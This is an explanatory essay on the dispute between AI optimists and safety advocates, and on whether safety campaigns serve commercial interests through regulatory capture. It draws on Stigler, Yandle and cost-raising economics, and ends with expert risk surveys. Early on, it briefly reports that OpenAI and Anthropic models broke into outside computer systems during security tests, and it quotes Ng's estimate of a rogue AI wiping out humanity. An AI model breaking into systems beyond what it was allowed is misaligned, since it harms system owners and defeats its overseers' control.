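# The split between AI optimists and AI safety advocates, and whether safety campaigns serve commercial interests

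## The camps, and what the safety side is accused of

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is both a research field and a political cause. Researchers in the field study how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control. Supporters of the cause want binding limits, mandatory tests or a slower pace for the most capable systems, because they think such systems could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Many researchers, investors and company heads think this fear is badly exaggerated. Some of them also accuse safety campaigns of serving the commercial interests of the leading AI companies, whatever the campaigners believe.

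Whether AI is dangerous is a separate question from whether warnings about it serve commercial interests. A company can make money from a warning that is true, and someone who issues a false warning can sincerely believe it.

Most of the people in this dispute belong to a technocratic elite, meaning people whose influence on AI policy rests on technical standing, company position or investment. Three examples, none of them elected, are Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind present AI; Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

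### Three camps

AI optimists expect the benefits of AI to far outweigh its harms, and they oppose most special restrictions on developing it. Andreessen takes the most sweeping position. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he argued that companies should build AI as quickly and aggressively as they wish. Fortune (2023) summarised his view of the state's job as stopping wealthy companies from designing rules that only they can meet. Four months later he published a manifesto that listed "tech ethics" among its enemies. Axios, in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), reported his argument that a focus on regulation could deprive humanity of breakthroughs on the scale of electricity and vaccines.

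Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, wants more from government. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he told a US Senate forum in late 2023 that lawmakers should regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone. He compared the technology to electric motors. A powerful motor can do more damage than a weak one, but either can go into a dangerous medical device, so he thought it sensible to regulate the devices. For the same reason, he rejected rules that apply to a model because of the amount of computation used to train it. He favoured safety rules for self-driving cars, fairness rules for lending software, disclosure requirements for platforms with very many users, and funding for public agencies to estimate the risks.

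Ng also showed how such an estimate might go. He gave a chance of less than 0.1% to a leading AI system going rogue and settling on a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than 1% to other leading systems failing to raise the alarm or stop it, and less than 1% to the rogue system gaining the means. Multiplying these upper limits (0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01) gives one chance in ten million over a century. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable. He based the 0.1% on the argument that advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests, as Axios reported in *AI's manifesto war* (2026). These incidents weaken Ng's argument, but they do not refute his number, because the models were not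 trying to kill anyone. Hinton pointed to escapes of this sort when he shared a stage with Ng that August, according to Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*.

Safety advocates, as the term is used here, think advanced AI could cause catastrophe and want binding limits, tests or a slowdown. Hinton is the best known. Others include Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and the optimist Yann LeCun, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. In February, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported Russell's warning that the race between companies could end in human extinction. Safety advocates' demands vary widely. In October 2023, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other academics and experts proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety,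 VentureBeat reported. Others want independent audits before a company may train a large model. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for an indefinite halt.

Present-harms critics distrust both camps. They hold that the main problems are those AI already causes: bias, surveillance, lost work and concentrated power. Prominent critics include Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, both formerly of Google, and Emily Bender of the University of Washington. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) asked for laws that make developers label synthetic media, document their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for their products' outputs. They also wanted the people affected to have a say, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies have taken, and the workers who filter disturbing output. Their demand for more regulation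 separates them from the optimists, even where both mock the fear of extinction.

The heads of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, do not fit into one camp. Altman has warned of extinction, invited Congress to regulate and recommended licences for AI systems above a certain level of capability, while running a company that is racing to build such systems. Axios described him in August 2026 as trying to occupy both sides of the divide. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman have together given $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) places on the side opposed to most regulation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wants a federal agency that could block the release of a model, while his company competes for the lead. Altman and Amodei both act on the optimists' belief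 that the technology is worth building soon, and voice the advocates' belief that it could go catastrophically wrong. This makes their warnings hard to weigh, because the warnings deserve more credence if they lose the companies money than if they earn it.

Some people expect AI to advance fast without being optimistic about how it will turn out. Bengio has written that his apprehension grew as language models made giant leaps. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought that rivals were overrating their progress and that regulating research would do harm, The Decoder reported in *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. He thought dangerous machines were far off and controllable ones possible. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as normal technology*, are also unalarmed. They want society to become more resilient to accidents and misuse, and they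 argue that drastic measures against a supposed superintelligence would make matters worse. Gebru and her colleagues also doubt AI's powers, but they still expect it to cause harm.

Events since 2023 have weakened forecasts of slow AI progress more than forecasts of a good outcome. Axios reported that by August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had made advances on ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. This is evidence against the view that superhuman performance was remote. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan's claim in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform society "over decades", because a proof in group theory doesn't measure how fast society is changing. It is not evidence either way on whether people will keep control of AI.

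### From a shared letter to an accusation

In January 2015, people from both sides of the present divide signed an open letter calling for research on how to make AI robust and beneficial. It was issued by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks (human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future). Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the founders of the AI company DeepMind were among the first 150 or so signers. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, circulated the letter partly to find common ground between colleagues who feared superintelligent machines and colleagues such as Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was giving the field a bad name. Agreement was easy at that point because the letter committed its signers to research and required no company to give anything up.

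The institute's next famous letter, at the end of March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Musk, Bengio and Russell. No pause followed. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Gebru and her colleagues responded within days that it steered attention to imagined "powerful digital minds" and away from exploited workers, synthetic media and the concentration of power.

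When they replied, they already suspected that the letter served particular interests. Mitchell told reporters that its narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Reuters noted in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). More than 350 people had signed it, among them Hinton, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. The sentence names no policy, so people who would have disagreed about a pause could all sign it. Readers wondered why the men building the most advanced systems had publicly ranked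 their own product with nuclear war.

A week later, in his June essay, Andreessen offered an explanation based on Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol. Devout Baptists wanted the ban because they thought drink was ruining the country, and bootleggers wanted it because they would grow rich selling illegal liquor. Fortune (2023) reported that he applied the comparison to AI, saying that some people sincerely fear the technology and others stand to profit from regulation. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted his conclusion that the bootleggers usually win, and get "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel". Proving that Hinton or Bengio is sincere would not refute this argument, because Andreessen already accepts that some supporters of regulation are sincere.

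In October 2023 two eminent scientists, Ng and LeCun, took up the theme. Ng wrote in his newsletter, The Batch (2023), on 25 October that sensational claims about extinction would cause serious harm. A few days later he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source software. LinuxInsider carried the remarks in *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. On 29 October, in a post that DailyAI reproduced, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of massive corporate lobbying and of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He told Hinton and Bengio that they were giving the lobbyists ammunition.

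Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the threat, and Business Insider quoted him calling this a "datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory". Hassabis denied that his company sought regulatory capture. He told CNBC that he worried about near-term harms such as bias and deepfakes, misuse by bad actors, and control of more advanced systems later on (NBC Chicago, *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*). LeCun withdrew part of his accusation. He wrote that he would not use the word "lying" and that he thought some of the company leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk", though wrong and rather too sure that only they could be trusted with the technology.

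The accusers had interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in technology start-ups, which strict rules might burden. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away while OpenAI sold access to closed ones, so a law against open models would have hurt his employer first. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, list both men among those whose claims of regulatory capture seem self-serving. An argument from motive therefore applies to everyone in the dispute, though these interests do not make the accusation false, just as Altman's shares or salary would not make a warning false. Ng conceded something similar in The Batch (2024), where he listed the rewards for raising alarm at length and then wrote that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that policies are better argued on their merits.

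By late 2026 the three camps have splintered and partly switched positions. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing ideologies rather than the expected two sides, and Gage counts six factions in American politics, including two sorts of populists. The heads of the three leading developers have moved towards the safety advocates, at least in their public statements. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all asked in July for outside tests of frontier models. *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou, 2026) reports Amodei's call on 12 September for the industry to slow down, along with hardware makers' rebuttals. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argue that wide access to powerful AI is safer than control by a few. Gage puts spending by AI-focused political committees in the November midterm elections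 at $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from the safety and populist side. The old accusation that safety campaigns serve commercial interests has also returned, louder than before. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) contends that industry insiders are amplifying it for reasons of their own, while granting that well-funded groups promote the safety warnings too.

### What the accusation contains

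Andreessen and LeCun both used the term "regulatory capture", which has a narrow sense and a broad one. In the narrow sense, which goes back to work George Stigler published in 1971, established firms support strict rules such as licences because the rules keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI use the term this way. They follow later scholarship in defining capture more broadly, as any policy outcome against the public interest that industry brings about by influencing policymakers. This includes rules too strict for newcomers, as well as rules too weak to protect anybody, exemptions for favoured companies, agencies without the funds to enforce the law, and weak federal statutes that override stronger state ones.

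Both parts of the broad definition have to hold. A law that enriches OpenAI is not capture if OpenAI did nothing to bring it about, and lobbying that produces a good law is not capture either. For AI, the public-interest part is the hardest to judge. A licence requirement for training large models, for example, would shut out some competitors. That may be justified if the models are as dangerous as Hinton believes, but not if they are harmless. So nobody can tell from a rule's text whether it is capture without taking some view of the risk, which the camps disagree about.

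What can be tested are narrower claims, and the accusation contains at least five of them.

Ng and Andreessen argue that safety rules create a barrier to entry, which shuts out smaller rivals and so profits incumbents. Ng told the Senate forum that large companies wanted licensing and heavy reporting duties in order to "pull up the ladder". The mechanism is plausible, because a company with hundreds of lawyers and security staff can handle a certification process that would put a start-up out of business. Records of incumbents lobbying for rules whose costs fall mainly on others would support the claim, as would a drop in new competitors once such rules take effect. Exemptions for small developers would count against it, as would incumbents fighting the bills that supposedly benefit them. Intention and effect need separate evidence, because a rule can entrench OpenAI even if nobody there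 asked for it, and a company can seek a barrier without getting one.

According to the weak-rules claim, companies talk about safety to get mild or self-written rules instead of stricter ones. The early history gives this some support. In July 2023, two months after the Statement on AI Risk, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic formed a trade organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, to help craft policy for their own technology, as Confino (2023) reported. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He expects binding rules to follow once the tests work. The claim is more plausible if companies praise regulation in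 public but water down particular bills in private, and less plausible if they back laws that would impose serious penalties on them. Amodei's proposed agency, which could block a release from its first day, would count against the claim if Anthropic works to get it passed. Evidence that companies want weak rules is often evidence against the claim that they want entry barriers, since a voluntary code keeps nobody out, so people who make both claims should say which rule they mean.

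Optimists and present-harms critics both claim that talk of extinction distracts from harms happening now. Gebru and colleagues point to exploitation and concentrated power, while Ng worried that Congress and the White House, with limited time, would overlook risky products already on sale. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied in 2023 that societies can manage several risks at once. Researchers can test the distraction claim with measurements. If attention is fixed, news coverage, legislative time and public concern about bias or job loss should fall as coverage of extinction rises, and people who read a warning about extinction should then care less about present harms. If concern about one danger of AI increases concern about the others, these measures should rise together. Hassabis's list of three worries is weak evidence either way, because a chief executive risks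 nothing by mentioning bias.

The publicity claim holds that warnings of danger advertise how powerful a company's product is. Ng argued in 2024 that a technology that can destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". He added that alarm is an easy way to get attention, and that it lets a company present itself as the safe supplier among dangerous ones. The claim would be stronger if investors paid more or customers bought more after a warning, and weaker if warnings drove away customers, frightened investors or led to costly new restrictions. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that the company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. He concludes that the stories about hidden motives are clearly false. His evidence is good against the idea that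 the warnings began as a sales pitch, but it doesn't show whether they help sales now, which they could do even if they are sincere.

The last accusation is that safety advocates depend on AI companies, or on those companies' investors, for money, jobs and access. Gebru and colleagues made a version of this claim in 2023 about academics in general, whom they called "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Ng's version concerned non-profits, which he said "create phantoms" to raise funds to fight them. Advocates who rely on company money should go easy on companies, but those who raise money from donors' fears should exaggerate the danger and attack the companies hard. Grant records and employment histories can establish that ties exist. Showing that they influence advocates' positions would take evidence that advocates with company links ask for milder rules than those without, or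 that views shift when the funding does. Hinton's resignation from Google is real evidence against the claim, but he was famous and at the end of a long career, which made his choice easier than that of a thirty-year-old safety researcher with a job offer from Anthropic.

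## How safety rules could profit established companies

Of the five claims, the one about entry barriers has the most developed theory. Economists worked it out in the 1970s and 1980s from the histories of oil, trucking, liquor and coal. The theory explains how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money, but it also implies that many rules, including strict ones, would not benefit the company.

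### Why an industry would want regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit, contrary to the usual belief that it mainly protects the public. Governments, unlike companies, can compel people. They can tax, forbid trade and decide who may open an airline or a bank, so a company that can steer those decisions has an advantage over its competitors.

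Stigler listed four favours an industry might seek: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine) and price-fixing. He saw a drawback to cash, which is that an industry has to share it with newcomers. The American quota on imported oil, for example, was costing consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. By Stigler's figures, refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they hadn't had to share it with everyone who opened a new refinery. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The federal Civil Aeronautics Board, for instance, had not let in a single new trunk airline since it began work in 1938.

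Such policies survive in a democracy because the few who gain from them follow them more closely than the many who lose. A voter who loses a few dollars a year to an oil quota has little reason to study oil policy, while a refiner who gains millions has good reason to fund a campaign.

Of Stigler's examples, limits on truck weights come closest to a safety rule. By the early 1930s every American state had them. They protected roads from damage by heavy trucks, but railways, which were losing freight to trucks, also stood to gain. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the 48 states, Stigler found that limits on four-wheeled trucks were looser where farms had many trucks, where railway hauls were long (which made trucks a weaker competitor) and where the roads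 were good. Together, these factors accounted for half of the variation between states. So the railways' interest shaped the limits, but road quality mattered too, which suggests that states were also trying to protect their roads.

Stigler's evidence on licensing, the policy Altman recommended to Congress for AI, is weaker. He expected states to license an occupation sooner where its members were numerous and concentrated in cities, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were "not robust". He did find that states with a lot of livestock were slower to license vets, whose customers, the livestock farmers, were a well-defined group that could organise against higher fees. A barrier to entry in AI would also face opponents able to organise, including rich companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen's firm, so Stigler's theory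 predicts a fight over AI licences with no sure winner.

Economists have since qualified the thesis. According to a ProMarket retrospective on the article's fiftieth anniversary, its most famous line, about regulation acquired by industry, is overstated. Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, now accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts. His example is the American requirement to prove new drugs safe and effective, because large drug companies can afford the trials far more easily than small innovators. His version fits the AI dispute better than Stigler's original because it allows that a rule could both prevent disasters and protect OpenAI from competition.

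### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's account largely leaves out campaigners who have nothing to sell. The economist Bruce Yandle came across such campaigners after he joined a federal council in 1976 to review the cost of proposed regulations. He had expected companies to be united against expensive rules, but some industry representatives were afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of those rules.

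Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this with the comparison that Andreessen later borrowed. Its example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, leaving bootleggers as the only sellers that day. Politicians can give the Baptists' reasons in public and accept help from both groups.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that bootleggers care about the details of a rule and not its principle, which critics of AI safety often miss. A Baptist might happily ban drinking alcohol on Sundays as well as selling it, but no bootlegger would. Yandle's favourite illustration is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power station to install costly scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because the law took away the advantage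 of cleaner western coal. A plain limit on emissions would have let power stations buy the cleaner coal instead.

Yandle drew on cases like this to list signs that bootleggers are at work: a law prescribes a technology instead of a result, treats new plants more harshly than old ones, or uses a grandfather clause to exempt whatever is already running. An AI law would match the list if it made OpenAI's existing test procedure compulsory or exempted models already on sale. A law that capped the risk and let each developer choose the method would match it less well.

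Yandle has applied the theory to AI himself. In *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published in Reason, he wrote that Altman's call for licences "may well be altruistic—who can know?" He argued that licensing could still give OpenAI a first-mover advantage, because the company would help set the standards that later companies had to meet. The article shows that OpenAI had something to gain, but it gives no evidence that this was why Altman asked for licences.

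### Raising a rival's costs

The economics paper *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways for a dominant company to hurt smaller ones. It can sell below cost until they go bankrupt, but it loses money for as long as the price war lasts, and the plan may not work. Or it can raise their costs, which makes them cut output at once, even if they stay in business. The dominant company can then raise its price or take their customers without ever having made a loss. One method the paper lists is a compulsory product standard, which might shut rivals out at almost no cost to a dominant company that already meets it.

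Their model has one dominant company and a fringe of small ones that take its price as given. Suppose a rule raises everybody's costs. The dominant company gains if

*k* × (rise in the small companies' marginal cost) > (rise in its own average cost),

where *k* = *e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + *d*].

Here *m* is the dominant company's market share. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by *d* percent and the small companies expand their output by *e* percent. The left-hand side is the price increase if the dominant company keeps its output the same. If *d* and *e* are both 1 and the company has half the market, *k* is one third, so the rule has to raise the rivals' costs more than three times as much as its own. With 80% of the market, *k* falls to one sixth. A dominant company with very small rivals therefore gains little from this method, because the rivals hardly affect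 the price.

That formula is for costs that grow with each unit sold, but most of the costs of an AI safety rule would be fixed. Lawyers, test reports and security staff cost about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that the older theory concentrated on variable costs, and they extend it to fixed ones. A fixed cost can determine whether a company enters the market, even though it doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer.

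### A worked example

An established company might earn $100 million when it has the market to itself and $80 million when a rival is present. The rival enters if it expects any profit. Without a safety rule, it enters, and the established company earns $80 million. A new safety rule would cost each company it covers a fixed $10 million.

| The rule and the rival | Does the rival enter? | Incumbent's profit | Change |
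|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Yes | 80 | |
| Rule costs both 10; rival expects to earn 8 before paying it | No | 90 | +10 |
| Rule costs both 10; rival expects to earn 15 before paying it | Yes | 70 | −10 |
| Small companies exempt; rival expects to earn 8 or 15 | Yes | 70 | −10 |
| Rule costs incumbent 2 and rival 10; rival expects to earn 8 before paying it | No | 98 | +18 |

The same rule gains the incumbent 10 in one case and loses it 10 in another, depending only on how much profit the rival expected. When both companies bear the same cost, the incumbent benefits only if the rule costs more than the rival expects to earn and less than the 20 that competition would take from the incumbent. An incumbent looking for a barrier therefore wants a moderately strict rule. A rule costing 25 would keep out both rivals in the table, but it would leave the incumbent with 75, which is less than it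 would earn with no rule.

The incumbent also has to guess whether the rule will keep the rival out, because companies don't publish the profits they expect from markets they haven't entered. If *q* is the chance that it will, the incumbent's expected gain is 20*q* minus its own cost of complying. If complying costs 10, the rule is worth backing only when exclusion is more likely than not. If the incumbent already does most of what the rule demands and has to spend only 2 more, a chance of just over 10% is enough. So a company that campaigns to make its own procedures compulsory deserves more suspicion than one that campaigns for testing in general.

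The claim that safety rules keep out competitors depends on compliance having high fixed costs, rivals being barely able to afford to compete, and small companies not being exempt. All three conditions are open to doubt in AI. Training a frontier model is so expensive that compliance may add little to the total cost, in which case a rival that can afford to train one can probably afford to comply. The rules would more plausibly hurt smaller developers with modest revenue and models just large enough to be covered.

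AI also has several incumbents, whereas the example has one. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, says the lead in frontier AI has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and concludes that this pressure gives incumbents a strong reason to seek protection. That may be true, but a seventh competitor takes less business from each of six companies than a second takes from a monopolist, and every incumbent benefits from a barrier to entry whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying. Stigler recognised this free-rider problem but could offer only a conjecture in response, that concentrated industries invest more in getting legislation.

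An exemption for small companies changes the result, as the table shows, because only the incumbent then pays. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) takes roughly this approach, aiming a frontier AI law at large developers regardless of which models they train. Thresholds based on the model become outdated faster. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover far more models as the technology advances, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. An incumbent could accept such an exemption now and fight any attempt to raise the threshold later. A company just under the limit may also prefer not to grow past it.

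Stigler's own evidence suggests that legislators often grant exemptions for small firms. When the government handed out oil import quotas, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest got 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Those refineries already existed, though, and R Street observes that a company not yet founded has no lobbyist or congressman.

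### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, are the rivals most exposed to safety rules. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. A closed model such as ChatGPT stays on its maker's computers, and customers pay to use it.

Money is only part of the difficulty. Ball lists safeguards that a frontier developer might have to provide, such as monitoring for illicit requests and making a model hard to trick. Developers of open-weight models often can't monitor how people use them. They also can't promise that safeguards will stay in place, because anyone who has the weights can remove them, often with very little computing power. In the example above, such a developer couldn't meet the duty by spending 10 or any other sum. An exemption for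 small companies wouldn't help a developer as big as Meta.

The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from certain disclosure and documentation duties, but a developer that makes money from the product loses the exemption, as *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) explains. The exemption therefore helps academics and hobbyists much more than companies trying to make money from an open model, which are the kind of rivals an incumbent would worry about. Burdening those companies could also hurt start-ups that build on free models because they can't afford to train their own.

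A ban on open models can't recall copies that people have already made. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access by itself moves the security problem into places that are harder to see and govern. It recommends several layers of safeguards, along with legal liability for companies that distribute open models commercially. If the argument is right, a ban would improve safety less than its supporters hope. It could still benefit established companies, because banks and hospitals obey the law and would have to go back to suppliers of closed models.

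A rule that falls hardest on open models is poor evidence of capture, because the ease of removing these models' safeguards both makes compliance impossible and frightens safety advocates. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change with the next generation. Someone who thinks the risk now outweighs the benefits will want such a rule, which would hurt Meta and help OpenAI, even if they have no financial interest in either company.

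### Why AI is thought prone to capture

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, which he defines as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. This definition covers government agencies and non-profits as well as companies. Metcalf argues for caution about safety rules but does not oppose them in principle. He sets out the harms and injustices that captured rules are likely to bring, then criticises the proposals for preventing them.

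Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Metcalf for three features that make an industry vulnerable: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Dickinson, a law professor who thinks existing general law can handle most new technology, says that agencies struggle to hire experts, and that even the experts they hire can't see how a model behaves with real customers, so they ask the companies. The companies describe their own procedures as "best practices", and competitors with a different design or less money find the resulting standard hard to meet. Customers then pay more and wait longer for better products, and a law meant to restrain a few powerful companies can entrench them. If AI is as hazardous as safety advocates think, a standard copied from current practice may also fail to reduce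 the hazard.

Dickinson's main example is California's consumer privacy law of 2018. Industry groups set out to shape the bill and did not try to kill it. The resulting law had vague definitions, useful exceptions, and costs that large companies could absorb more easily than small ones. Yet he grants that it expanded people's rights and that nobody need have acted in bad faith. His closing line, that the alternative to the status quo is "whatever Google might wish the law to be", therefore goes further than his evidence supports.

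Ball shares much of this worry about a central regulator, but he writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. His support is thin, a footnote about how cleverly Amazon used existing antitrust law, but the remark is a reason to question the assumption that every large company wants a licence. Ball worries more about doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who all stand to lose work to AI and could focus their lobbying on a central regulator. They might get a rule, for example, that a licensed professional has to review any AI output that competes with the profession. That would be full regulatory capture, and it would harm AI companies, among others.

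### What a motive can and cannot show

Like Andreessen, R Street accepts that many safety advocates are sincere. It adds that their alliances with industry "need not be cynical", since some in the industry may share their fears. The theory predicts the same effect on competition whatever the motives, so it can help in judging a rule but is little help in judging the people who support it.

A speaker's motive affects how much a warning should count as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the next generation of models will be seriously dangerous, and then hears the head of an AI company say that it will be. If he would certainly have said so either way, because the claim is good for business, the estimate should stay at 10%. If he would be three times as likely to say it when it is true as when it is false, the estimate should rise to 25%. His motive can't push the estimate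 below 10%, just as drug companies' profits from compulsory trials are not evidence that untested drugs are safe. Lowering the estimate would take evidence about the models themselves, or about what people with no stake in the matter believe.

A company's reasons for supporting a rule are also hard to determine. It may want to exclude rivals. It may accept a rule now because it expects a harsher one later, a motive that R Street also mentions. It may fear its own product, or be willing to spend more on safety only if its competitors have to do the same. Some theory supports this last motive. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* models a developer that builds a general system and a specialist company that adapts it for customers, and finds that a well-placed safety rule can leave both better off without shutting out any newcomer. Small companies sometimes want rules too. In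 November 2023, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* noted that even challengers were asking governments to intervene.

The theory also predicts complaints about capture. Stigler explained burdensome regulations in the same way as profitable ones, by which group had more power, so an industry is burdened when some other group has more. A company that expects to lose under a safety law has a reason to fight it, and it will do better by denouncing a cartel than by complaining about its costs. A post on the forum LessWrong calls this tactic *Reverse regulatory capture* and says it works best on the people most suspicious of corporate power.

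### What each claim predicts

The claims can be told apart by what each one predicts a company will lobby for.

A company that wanted to keep out competitors would lobby for licences and for fixed requirements that it already meets. It would oppose exemptions for small developers, or accept them only with thresholds that will soon be out of date. It would want the rules to be mandatory, well enforced and applied to open-weight models. Yandle noted that bootleggers can usually leave enforcement to the Baptists, so such a company might welcome safety groups monitoring its competitors.

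A company that wants weak rules should ask for nearly the opposite, such as voluntary commitments or a mild federal law that overrides stricter state ones. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) describes a subtler method, in which companies influence how governments oversee them by deploying technology that is supposed to protect the public. Such a company would also want protection from lawsuits. Ball's plan offers some, since developers who volunteer for certification by private bodies would escape liability when customers misuse a model. Ball defends the plan as good for the public, but a company could support it out of self-interest. Frontier developers should also try to shift duties onto the businesses that adapt their models. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* presents a model in which a weak rule aimed mainly at those businesses can lead to less total investment in safety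 than no rule at all. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about such outcomes, including weak rules and no rules.

If the distraction claim is right, companies should support laws about bioweapons and runaway systems while fighting laws about copyright, bias and working conditions. If the publicity claim is right, companies should do hardly any lobbying. They should give their warnings in interviews and to investors, and lose interest when a legislator proposes a bill that addresses those warnings with penalties. The dependence claim is about advocates, and it doesn't clearly predict how companies would lobby.

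A company that honestly fears powerful models is the hardest to classify. It would want rules to cover small and open-weight developers, since a dangerous model is dangerous whoever trains it, and on that point its lobbying would look just like an attempt to keep out competitors. Its motives should show in its response to provisions that lower the cost of complying with a rule without affecting safety, such as public money for small companies' tests or freedom to reach the required level of safety by a different method. Only a company that wants to keep out competitors has reason to oppose these provisions.

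## What surveys of experts find

A warning from the head of an AI company may be good for business, so it helps to know what people with less commercial interest believe. Several organisations have surveyed AI researchers, forecasters and officials. None of them is entirely disinterested, since AI researchers benefit when the field looks promising and safety researchers when it looks dangerous. But most answered confidentially and had no product to promote.

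The best-known results are 3%, 5%, 10% and 25%. They come from different questions put to different people, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions). The survey is meant to map the beliefs behind what *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) calls "the clashing narratives around AI". According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part in August and September 2025: 97 staff of policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry.

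The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines this as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start, which today would be over 800 million people. The median expert put the chance that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some optimists expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before one this large could happen.

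Most experts thought smaller disasters were likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

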